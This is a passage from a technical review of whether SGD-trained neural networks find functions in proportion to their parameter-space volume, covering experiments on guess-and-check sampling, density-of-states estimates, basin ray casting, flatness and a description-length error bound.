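In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2020) compared training and sampling function by function. In their main experiment, a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so about 10^30 functions were compatible with the training set.

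To estimate how often training finds each function, they trained the network a million times from random starting points. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each set of 100 labels came up. For the sampling side, they used the same infinite-width approximation as Valle Pérez and colleagues. With a squared-error loss, this gave them a posterior, which they sampled directly, also a million times.

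The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior sample. In both samples, a few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability, and the two probabilities of such a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88 percent for the trained networks and 1.61 percent for the posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for convolutional networks on clothing images, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. The agreement was weaker with the cross-entropy loss, where they needed a further approximation.

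The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function was roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. Two learners that misclassify the same few images at the same rates will therefore agree on the probability of almost every function.

Not every accurate learner matches SGD this closely. The experiment also included the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error was 1.69 percent, between the other two, but the functions found in ten million samples from it made up only 65.8 percent of SGD's probability. Random sampling therefore predicted the results of ordinary training better than this idealized form of gradient descent did.

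Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic argument for why gradient descent might find functions in proportion to their volume. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training arrives at that function. If one function has many orders of magnitude more volume than another, it probably also has a much larger basin of attraction, whatever the details of the optimizer. The argument fails if the volumes are similar, because those details can then determine which function training finds.

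They tested this by randomizing 20 percent of the training labels, which makes the posterior much more even. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 percent of the posterior sample, but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. Trained networks had an average error of 13.4 percent, compared with 5.80 percent for sampling. So when the labels are noisy, training can find many functions that have very little volume, and have higher error as a result.

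Optimizer settings affect error even with clean labels. With the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, average error rose from 1.13 percent with batches of 32 images to 2.67 percent with batches of 512. Volumes don't depend on batch size, so they can't explain the increase. Mingard and colleagues regard the difference as a second-order effect.

This experiment is the best direct evidence that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Its main weakness is that the volumes come from an approximation for infinitely wide networks. It also provides little evidence for or against singular learning theory. The approximation predicted how often training found each function without using λ or the geometry around any trained network's parameters, but a supporter of the theory would also expect training to resemble the posterior.

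### Guess and check on a handful of images

Guess and check works on real networks, so it avoids the infinite-width approximation. Ping-yeh Chiang and co-workers tried it in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), which proposed the volume hypothesis. They reported that randomly drawn networks predicted about as well as trained networks with similar losses. They concluded that good generalization comes mainly from the architecture, and that any bias of SGD is secondary.

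The method works only on tiny datasets. If a random network's labels were independent coin flips, fitting 16 two-class examples would take about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the match to how Chiang and co-workers had initialized SGD. Peleg and Hein used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and with each method collected 2,000 networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Chiang and co-workers had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't change the predicted labels, but it strongly affects SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients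 then become tiny and training practically stops, even if the decision boundary still runs close to the training images.

With these weights, test accuracy averaged 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With Kaiming initialization, the usual choice in practice, guess and check did about as well as before, but SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 percent.

Comparing networks with similar losses also requires normalizing the loss, because scaling up the weights of a network that fits the training data lowers its loss without changing the labels it predicts. Chiang and co-workers divided the output by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein argue that this is misleading for networks of different widths, and instead divide by the steepest slope of the output that they find at any training or test image. At a fixed loss, wider random networks are more accurate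 under Chiang and co-workers' normalization but less accurate under Peleg and Hein's. The average accuracy of networks found by guess and check, which doesn't depend on the normalization, hardly changed with width.

Peleg and Hein found that networks trained with SGD clearly became more accurate as they got wider. They tested a fully connected network, LeNet and a small residual network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The probability that a randomly drawn network fits the training data stayed about the same as width increased. This supports the claim by Valle Pérez and colleagues that adding parameters barely changes the function prior, but it also means that the prior can't explain why wider trained networks predict better.

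With more layers, guess and check consistently did worse, and SGD either did worse or stayed the same. Because the decline appeared with both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with enough data.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. A method that sampled networks that fit the training data by volume would not tend to move to ones with higher test accuracy. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

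The claim that SGD samples functions in proportion to their volume is wrong for this task, although volume still accounts for much of SGD's success. A learner that chose among all labelings with equal probability would score 50 percent on new images of 0s and 7s. Guess and check scored 82.8 percent, so the parameter-function map provides 33 of the 46 points by which SGD beats chance. But SGD made fewer than a quarter as many errors as guess and check.

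### Width and depth in a solvable model

Extra width neither helped nor hurt guess and check in these experiments. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that extra width seriously hurts guess and check in a simpler model. The learner has to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. The learner writes the matrix as a product of weight matrices, as a linear network does, possibly with an activation function between them.

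Suppose, for example, that a 2×2 matrix has rank 1 and we know three of its entries. A product with a single hidden unit always has rank at most 1, so the three entries determine the fourth, as long as none of them is zero. With thousands of hidden units, each entry is a sum of thousands of random terms, so the four entries behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution. Guess and check can still find a product that matches the three known entries, but its fourth entry is essentially random.

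The theorem says that, for a fixed tolerance on the training loss, the probability that guess and check generalizes approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the data as the width k grows. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The activation has to be antisymmetric, like tanh or no activation, which excludes ReLU. For products of two matrices without an activation, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the target matrix under suitable conditions. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which gradient descent generalizes better than guess and check.

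Depth has the opposite effect. Each multiplication by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound, so a product of many random matrices is close to rank 1. If the target also has rank 1, the prior strongly favours matrices like it. Alexander and colleagues proved that in this case the probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. The theorem requires a linear activation and, unlike the width theorem, a prior that rescales the product to a fixed size.

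Their experiments with rank-1 5×5 matrices and 15 measurements followed the same pattern, even with leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers.

The width theorem shows that the volume hypothesis doesn't hold for all overparameterized models. It doesn't contradict the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found using infinitely wide networks, because the inputs are different. Matrix factorization is equivalent to a network whose inputs are all at right angles, and a very wide random network with an antisymmetric activation treats such inputs as unrelated. By contrast, two pictures of a 7 share many pixels, so even an infinitely wide network tends to give them the same label.

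The order of the limits matters for singular learning theory because the theorem holds the tolerance fixed while the network grows, whereas λ describes a fixed network as the tolerance shrinks. Alexander and colleagues note that their main theorem leaves open whether guess and check would generalize at any given width if the tolerance were small enough.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a generalization guarantee for ReLU networks of any depth. They draw the weights uniformly from a bounded range and keep only networks that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can compute the correct outputs closely enough. Then a random fitting network of width W and depth D gives a new input an output outside the tolerance with probability at most about w·d·W·D/n, where n is the number of training examples and logarithms and constants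 are left out. This extends the guarantee by Buzaglo and colleagues, which for deep networks required weights from a finite set of values.

The proof again relies on spare neurons. In a wide network, a large negative bias can keep a neuron switched off, and its outgoing weights can then take any values. The remaining weights need only be close to those of the small network. If the small network's output is very sensitive to its weights, the remaining weights must be extremely close to them, which reduces the volume. This is why the general bound increases with the small network's depth.

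The guarantee is too weak to account for any of the experiments. One example is a small network of width 10 inside one of width 1,000, both of depth 2. With 784 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.1, the error bound from the general formula falls below 100 percent only after about 1.2 million examples, even if we set the formula's unspecified constant to 1. The bound also grows in proportion to W, so it is compatible with random sampling getting worse as networks widen.

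Madhow and Wang extend the result to training labels that an adversary has corrupted. They show that a small network could fit the corrupted labels with narrow spikes and stay correct elsewhere. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, their bound on the error is roughly W·ε, where W is the network's width. With 20 percent of labels corrupted, the bound exceeds 100 percent for any network more than five neurons wide.

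### Counting networks that are too rare to draw

With a few hundred training images, randomly drawn parameters almost never fit the data. The physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced a method for counting such rare states in 2001. In its basic form, a program walks randomly through parameter space, changing a few parameters at each step. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. If the estimate for one combination is 1,000 times higher than for another, the program always accepts a move from the common combination to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 1,000. Each visit to a combination also raises its estimate slightly. Once the program visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts, and it continues with smaller adjustments.

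Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used this method and a variant for continuous parameters, which treats the parameters as atoms and the training loss as their energy. They confined all parameters to a bounded range and estimated the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. They then compared the typical network at each training loss with networks trained to the same loss by SGD with a tuned learning rate and batch size.

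At a training loss of 0.04 on 250 MNIST images, a typical convolutional network with 362 parameters had a test accuracy of about 76 percent, while SGD reached 68 percent. Typical networks also did better than SGD on a small spiral dataset, on house prices, and on deer and frog pictures with a ten-layer residual network. On predicting a property of polymers, where only the last part of a language model was free to vary, typical networks did slightly better or about the same.

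As a check, Yang and colleagues simulated the MNIST network as a physical system at low temperature, which should eventually reach the typical state. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 76 percent, even when they included only moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041.

These results support the volume hypothesis, but they also count against the idea that SGD samples by volume. If it did, its accuracy would match that of the typical network, not fall eight points short. The shortfall shrank as networks became wider, and on a spiral regression task it had disappeared at a width of 1,000, or about a million parameters. (They used Adam for that task because SGD did much worse.)

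The measurements also bear on singular learning theory, because they show how volume changes with the training loss. If volume is proportional to t^λ, a plot of log volume against log loss has slope λ. If accurate and inaccurate networks had different slopes, the ratio of their volumes would keep changing as the loss fell, until one kind dominated. On MNIST, the typical accuracy started to rise at a training loss of about 0.37 and levelled off at about 0.02, so the preference for accurate networks was largely established at a fairly coarse tolerance. This fits the prediction by Murfet's critic in the previous section that networks often favour the right function before λ log n outweighs the other terms. It isn't decisive, because different slopes above 0.02 could have produced the preference.

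### Whether more data closes the gap

Peleg and Hein found that networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data generalize much worse than trained networks, while Yang and colleagues found that they generalize better. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference, because the guess-and-check experiments used at most 32 examples. Pakman's group used the Wang–Landau method with 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. Their networks' weights are all either +1 or −1, and the base model has 75,958 of them. The longest run took 645 hours.

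The number of networks that fit every training image peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so a network picked at random from them would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The table compares this most common accuracy with the average test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the same base model.

| Training images | MNIST: random sampling | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: random sampling | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
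|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then to 13.5. Gradient descent was less accurate when it used small batches instead of the full dataset at each step, and the gap at 600 images was then only 6.7 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. The peak also narrowed with more data in every case, so the accuracies of fitting networks became more similar.

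The gap in percentage points can shrink just because both methods are approaching 100 percent accuracy, so it helps to compare their errors. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These mixed results don't show that random sampling would catch up if the training sets kept growing.

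Dataset size also can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical networks with only 250 MNIST images, and even with 40 points on the spiral task. Pakman and colleagues used 300 MNIST images and found random sampling 16.6 points behind. A more obvious difference is network size, which was 362 parameters in one case and 75,958 in the other. A very small network may be hard to train well by gradient descent, while random sampling avoids that difficulty.

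Width may therefore matter as much as data. Peleg and Hein found that increasing width helped SGD and left guess and check unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that it erased the advantage of random sampling, and in matrix factorization it provably makes guess and check generalize poorly. Pakman and colleagues report that random sampling improved with width, and they attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets. But training usually improved more. When they doubled the width of the hidden layer, the gap between gradient descent and random sampling grew in eight of the twelve comparisons across datasets, training set sizes and the two forms of gradient descent. In all four studies, then, gradient descent tends to gain on random sampling as width increases, although the studies differ on which method is better.

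Binary weights limit what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary networks. The guarantee by Buzaglo and colleagues requires weights that can be zero, because zero weights switch off neurons that a simple function doesn't need. With weights of +1 and −1, unneeded neurons can only cancel each other out, which may leave simple functions with less volume than they would have in an ordinary network. The results also provide no evidence about λ, because volume can't shrink smoothly when there are only finitely many parameter settings.

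### Whether the volume hypothesis is circular

Pakman and colleagues also object to the hypothesis itself. They write that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation, because whether a network generalizes also depends on the target.

In the earlier example of functions of seven binary digits, a training set might give 64 of the 128 outputs. Two target functions can agree on those 64 inputs and disagree on all the others. The same set of parameters then fits the training data for both targets. If nearly all the parameters in that set, by volume, predict the first target correctly on every unseen input, they are wrong on every unseen input for the second. So the claim that the parameters that generalize well fill most of the volume has a definite meaning only for a specified target.

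We also have to specify the prior. A ReLU network's weights can grow without limit without changing its labels, so a function's volume is infinite unless we restrict or weight the parameters. Guess and check on labels avoids much of this problem, but the comparison at equal loss did not avoid it, and two normalizations led to opposite conclusions about width.

The charge of tautology is less convincing, because the hypothesis can be false once we fix the network, the prior, the training set and the test distribution. Alexander and colleagues proved it false for wide matrix factorization.

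The hypothesis is still an incomplete explanation, because it leaves open why most networks that fit the training data predict well. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, which depends only on the learning setup. But neither simplicity bias nor the learning coefficient can explain good predictions without facts about the target.

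## Measured volumes around trained networks

The density-of-states runs in the previous section took up to four weeks on small networks. A much faster approach starts from one trained network and measures the low-loss region around it. People also call the size of this region a volume. Pakman and colleagues note that some recent work states the volume hypothesis in terms of such regions, whereas their own version concerns all the parameters that generalize well.

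A one-parameter model shows how these quantities differ. Suppose the model predicts w², the right answer is 1, and w lies between −2 and 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the squared error, w must be within about 0.005 of either 1 or −1. These two intervals cover about 0.02 of a range of length 4, so the function's share of parameter space is about 0.5 percent. The basin around w = 1 has half that share because it excludes the settings near −1. The learning coefficient λ is the rate at which either volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and here it is 1/2.

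### Casting rays from a trained network

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, measured basins as follows:

1. Start at the trained parameters and pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move in that direction until the loss reaches a cutoff, such as 0.1, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat this for many directions (they used 3,000).
4. Average rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

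In two dimensions, this means averaging r² and multiplying by π. For an ellipse that extends 1 unit from its centre in its narrow direction and 10 in its long one, r² averages 10 over all directions, which gives the correct area of 10π. But half the rays have an r² below 2. The average is much higher because of the few rays that point almost along the long axis.

This gets far worse in high dimensions. In a network with a million parameters, a ray that is 1 percent longer than another contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the average, so the longest ray practically determines the result.

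Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid with a million axes, half extending 1 unit from the centre and half extending 100. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of 1 and 100. But a random ray from the centre points partly along every axis, including the short ones, so it leaves the basin after about 1.4 units. A volume estimate based on such rays is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. Using more rays barely helps, because rays long enough to correct the average are too rare.

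The method almost always underestimates the volume, so an estimate is a safe lower bound. Because the method is correct on average and no ray contributes a negative amount, the chance of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10^−100.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often. They stretch each random direction along parameters that affect the outputs little and shrink it along parameters that affect them a lot, then correct for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal stretch would turn the basin into a ball of radius 10, and a single ray would give the exact answer. For large networks, they estimate the flatness from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps. Because overestimates are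 so unlikely, they can treat the stretch that gives the largest volume as the most accurate.

Some weights have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every image, and these make the plain volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure volume under the distribution of starting weights, which turns it into a probability. They also replace the loss with the KL divergence, which measures how far a network's output probabilities are from the trained network's.

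Scherlis and Belrose estimate that, for the small language model Pythia 31M, a random draw of parameters would match the trained model to within 0.01 nats with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 12 orders of magnitude per parameter. They say it is unclear how close such estimates are to the true values, and suggest checking them against a slower method that adds up sampling results over many temperatures.

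Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff on Pythia and found that the estimated volume shrank in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, the rate for a regular model. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are usually well below n/2. They attribute the difference to their use of KL divergence or to weighting the volume by the distribution of starting weights.

The rays may be another cause. In a model with 1,000 parameters whose loss is the sum of the squares of only 500 of them, λ is 250. A random ray has about half its squared length in the 500 curved directions, so it reaches a loss of t at a distance of about √(2t). Raising that distance to the power 1,000 gives a volume proportional to t^500, which is the regular rate. The method would give the slower rate of t^250 only if some rays lay almost entirely within the flat directions, and random rays practically never do.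 A slope of n/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network is regular.

### Networks trained to generalize badly

If volume explains why training finds networks that generalize, networks that fit the data but generalize badly should have small basins. Huang and colleagues produced such networks by "poisoning" the training: they trained on the correct labels as usual but also rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, the normally trained network reached 97.1 percent test accuracy and the poisoned one reached 28.2 percent, although both classified every training image correctly. The basins of the normally trained networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

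In a network with many parameters, a small difference in a basin's width makes a very large difference in its volume. With 270,000 parameters, the size of one network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a basin that is 9 percent wider in every direction has 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. They attribute the poisoned networks' smaller basins to decision boundaries that pass very close to the training examples, so a small change in the weights makes the network misclassify some of them.

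Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned network again ended up with the smaller volume, with or without the improved sampling. However, its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images also got much worse. Volume generally falls as a network learns, so Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first just slowed learning.

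In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used a simpler form of poisoning, adding mislabelled images to the training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding mislabelled images equal to about 3 percent of the original training set was usually enough to shrink the basin noticeably.

All these comparisons are between lower bounds, and the bound is looser for a basin with a more uneven shape, so a poisoned network could have a smaller estimate without having a smaller basin. The design is also a problem, because a poisoned network is trained to meet extra requirements that the normal network isn't. Its basin might be smaller because it learned more, whether or not what it learned was wrong.

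### More data, smaller basins

Fan and colleagues tested this by adding correctly labelled data. They trained fully connected networks on different amounts of MNIST, then measured the volume of each network's basin using the loss on the same small subset. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits any 60 of them, so it counts as a solution to the 60-image problem. Its test accuracy was 97.7 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for a network trained on only 60 images.

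The better network, trained on 60,000 images, had the smaller basin. When the loss was measured on 60 images, its rays were shorter by most statistics, including the mean, minimum and maximum. The result was the same on CIFAR-10. So extra training data shrinks the basin even when the labels are correct, although Fan and colleagues note that the same amount of mislabelled data shrinks it more.

These results partly support the volume account, because the excellent solution's small basin is a plausible reason that training on 60 images never finds it. But the results count against the idea that the largest basin generalizes best. The 67.5 percent accuracy is far above chance for ten classes, so a preference for large basins may steer training away from terrible solutions, but it also steers training away from the best ones.

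Fan and colleagues then measured each network's basin using the loss on its own training set. On the image datasets, the longest ray shrank roughly in proportion to D^α, where D is the number of training examples and α is negative. This held for training sets ranging from 0.1 percent of the data to all of it.

| Network | α | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
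| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 63.9% | 88.2% |

For the fully connected MNIST network, a thousand times more data shortens the longest ray by a factor of about 3.6. The network has about 235,000 parameters, so the basin's estimated volume falls by roughly 130,000 orders of magnitude. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network generalized better and its basin shrank more slowly. Fan and colleagues speculate that with a better-suited architecture, a small dataset gives a loss landscape closer to that of the full distribution.

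This power law does not measure λ, although volume also falls as a power of the number of examples in singular learning theory. In that theory, the tolerance shrinks as the number of examples grows, while Fan and colleagues kept the cutoff at 0.1 and compared different trained networks. The exponent also depends on how one measures it. For the fully connected MNIST network, a cutoff of 0.01 changes α from −0.18 to −0.26, and leaving out a correction for the scale of the weights changes it to −0.09.

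The pattern didn't hold for modular arithmetic or for a spiral-shaped dataset called the swiss roll. On these tasks, training sometimes found a network with a smaller basin than those of networks trained on more data. The differences were about as large as those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small basins, which together take up more volume than the few large ones. That would reconcile these results with the volume hypothesis, but it would also mean that the size of one basin isn't enough to test the hypothesis. The MNIST results that support the hypothesis have the same limitation.

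### Do flat solutions generalize?

The idea that flat minima generalize well goes back at least to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most definitions of flatness can't explain generalization in deep networks, particularly those with ReLU neurons. This is because rescaling ReLU weights, as described earlier, can make a minimum look much sharper without changing the function.

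Fan and colleagues show that in a model with two parameters that predicts w₁w₂x, this rescaling changes the shape of a basin but not its area. They leave open whether this holds more generally. It doesn't hold for their own MNIST network, where each neuron in the first hidden layer has 785 incoming parameters (784 weights and a bias) but 128 outgoing weights. Doubling a neuron's incoming parameters and halving its outgoing weights multiplies any finite basin volume by 2^657. Doing this to all 256 neurons in the layer raises the volume by about 50,000 orders of magnitude without changing the function the network computes. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling their random directions to match the size of the weights in each part of the network. They report the same trends without that correction, but with more variation.

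Flatness still has some predictive value when the training set is fixed. Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current parameters, gave larger basins and modestly better test accuracy. Smaller batches also gave larger basins and better accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their random seed, the relationship between basin size and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data.

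Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found exceptions even here. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, networks trained with weight decay, altered copies of the images or SAM itself often ended up in sharper minima, and sometimes generalized better. On artificial tasks, requiring a tighter decision boundary made the minima sharper even though the networks generalized perfectly, so the sharpness came from the function that the task required.

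*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flatness alone doesn't guarantee good generalization for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and much simpler than those of neural networks. In this setting, a form of gradient descent that seeks flat minima does reach one, but in some cases it generalizes strictly worse than ordinary gradient descent.

Grokking is another counterexample. Fan and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic for 5,000 epochs instead of 500. Over the extra epochs, training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically while the basin shrank steadily. Cullen and colleagues had found that λ fell as their networks generalized, which popular accounts would call a move to a wider basin. The setups differed, but the results are compatible because a basin can be small at a fixed cutoff and still shrink slowly as the cutoff tightens.

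### Ray casting on random networks

EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose work, used ray casting in the study of random networks described earlier. Volume did not shrink as depth and weight scale increased, and it did not predict which networks would learn modular addition. For example, ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked. EleutherAI concluded that a single number is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias.

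EleutherAI also tried using local volume to detect models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave, and to flag unusual inputs, but reports that other methods did better at both. Treating inputs with small volumes as unusual scored 0.38, where random guessing scores 0.5 and the best alternative scored 0.76. After these results, the group had no plans to continue this work. The failures suggest that the volume around one network is a poor measure of how complex its behaviour is. They don't refute the volume hypothesis, which concerns what training finds.

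### One basin and a whole function

The volume around one network could serve as a proxy for the function's total mass if the two were correlated. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) tested the related question of whether local flatness correlates with the function prior P(f) in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the trained parameters. For functions of seven binary digits, where they could estimate P(f) by counting, flatness and P(f) correlated fairly well among the 1,000 functions that training found most often.

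Zhang, Reid and colleagues trained networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of mislabelled data, which gave a wide range of test errors. The logarithm of P(f) correlated closely with test error under SGD, Adam and an optimizer designed to find flat regions. Flatness correlated only loosely with test error under SGD, and the correlation could break down under the other two optimizers.

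One training run shows why. A small network fit all 500 of its MNIST images after 140 epochs. For hundreds of epochs after that, the function and P(f) stayed the same, but the minimum became flatter as the loss kept falling. At epoch 639, the experimenters rescaled the weights by a factor of 5.9. Sharpness jumped, although the network still computed the same function, and then quickly fell back as training continued. Flatness therefore depends on where a network sits among the many settings that compute its function, while P(f) adds up all of those settings. (For images, P(f) again comes from the infinite-width approximation, so these experiments don't measure the mass directly.)

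Ray casting covers much more of parameter space than a small box, but it still misses everything that a straight low-loss path from the trained network can't reach. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) conjectures that wide networks have special solutions with such paths to every other solution that SGD finds, after the neurons are reordered to match. An ordinary trained network may not be one of these special solutions, so its rays may miss most of the low-loss region.

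A function's total mass depends on the number of its basins as well as their size. If one function has a single basin with a mass of 10^−100, and another has 10^30 basins with a mass of 10^−120 each, the second has ten billion times as much total mass. A basin defined by training loss can also contain several functions, because parameter settings that all fit the training images may label other images differently. Defining the basin by KL divergence on a broad set of inputs reduces this mixing of functions, but it doesn't account for a function's other basins.

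Scherlis and Belrose write the odds that training ends in region A rather than region B as

log(odds) = log(volume of A / volume of B) + log(density in A / density in B),

where volume means probability under the starting distribution, and density measures how much training has concentrated probability in each region, relative to that distribution. The strongest volume hypothesis says that the density term is zero when the two regions have equal training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and propose the weaker claim that the volume term is the larger of the two.

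Poisoned-network experiments estimate only the volume term, and only for the parts of A and B around particular trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already objected that differences in basin volume do not explain why solutions vary so much in volume. Testing the weaker claim also requires the density term. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, since the probability of starting in that set is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour.

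## Description length at a finite tolerance

A graph of −log₂ V(t) against log₂(1/t) shows both the coarse volume and the learning coefficient, λ. The vertical axis is the number of bits needed to find settings within t of the minimum loss, and each unit to the right on the horizontal axis halves the tolerance t. The height of the curve at a working tolerance is the coarse volume in bits, and its slope far to the right is λ.

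For the loss w², the curve is a straight line with slope 1/2. The line for the squeezed valley (1000w)⁴ starts 10 bits higher but has slope 1/4, so the two eventually cross. For w⁴ + 10⁻⁶·w², the slope rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

We therefore can't infer the height, or the slope anywhere else, from the slope in one range. The volume account uses the height at a fixed tolerance, while Watanabe's formula uses the slope in the limit.

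### Bushnaq's bound

In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq of the interpretability company Goodfire derives an error bound that lets us choose the tolerance. The learner sees an input, gives a probability to each of two labels, then finds out the right label and updates by Bayes' rule. Its loss on that example is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label. The prior is uniform over a box in parameter space. Now choose any setting w* in the box as a reference. The derivation has four steps:

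1. Multiply the learner's probabilities for the n correct labels. By Bayes' rule, the product equals the average, over the whole prior, of the probability that each setting gives to all n labels.
2. Keep only the settings that closely match w*, meaning that for every possible input and either label, their log₂ probability is within ε of the one w* gives. Dropping the other settings can only lower the average. Write the prior share of the settings we kept as 2^(−C), so that C is the number of bits needed to locate w* to within ε.
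3. Each of these settings loses at most ε bits more than w* on each example. Its probability for all n labels is therefore at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them.
4. So the learner's probability for all n labels is at least 2^(−C) · 2^(−nε) times that of w*.

Taking minus the logarithm gives

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + nε + C(w*, ε).

If locating w* to within 0.01 bits of loss per example takes 1,000 bits, then over 10,000 examples the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w*, or 0.11 bits per example. w* doesn't have to be perfect. The bound holds for every n, so it doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether n is large enough for an asymptotic formula.

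### Choosing the tolerance

A smaller ε reduces nε but raises C. If C follows a straight line on the graph, C = b + λ′·log₂(1/ε), then setting the bound's derivative to zero gives the best tolerance, ε = λ′/(n ln 2). As n increases, nε then stays constant and the bound grows as λ′ log₂ n.

With b = 1,000 and λ′ = 50, the best tolerance for 10,000 examples is about 0.007, and the learner's excess loss is at most 1,428 bits. For a million examples, the best tolerance is a hundred times smaller and the bound rises to 1,760 bits. The starting height b still makes up more than half of this bound, and the λ′ log₂ n term would dominate only with far more data.

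Bushnaq asks whether C follows a law like this in real networks, with an exponent λ′ as the counterpart of λ. If w* matches the true distribution, λ′ must be at least 2λ. This is because the expected loss rises only by about ε² when log-probabilities differ by a small amount ε, so a tolerance of ε on log-probabilities is at least as strict as a tolerance of about ε² on the loss.

To recover λ log n, we can replace the worst case in step 3 with an average. Suppose that every input comes from the same distribution and that w* gives the true label probabilities. The settings counted in V(t) then lose at most t more than w* on an average example. Because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, the learner's expected excess loss over n examples is at most

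−log₂ V(t) + nt.

If V(t) is close to c·t^λ, the bound is smallest at t = λ/(n ln 2), where it equals λ log₂ n plus a constant. The λ log₂ n term is the complexity penalty in the free energy, measured in bits.

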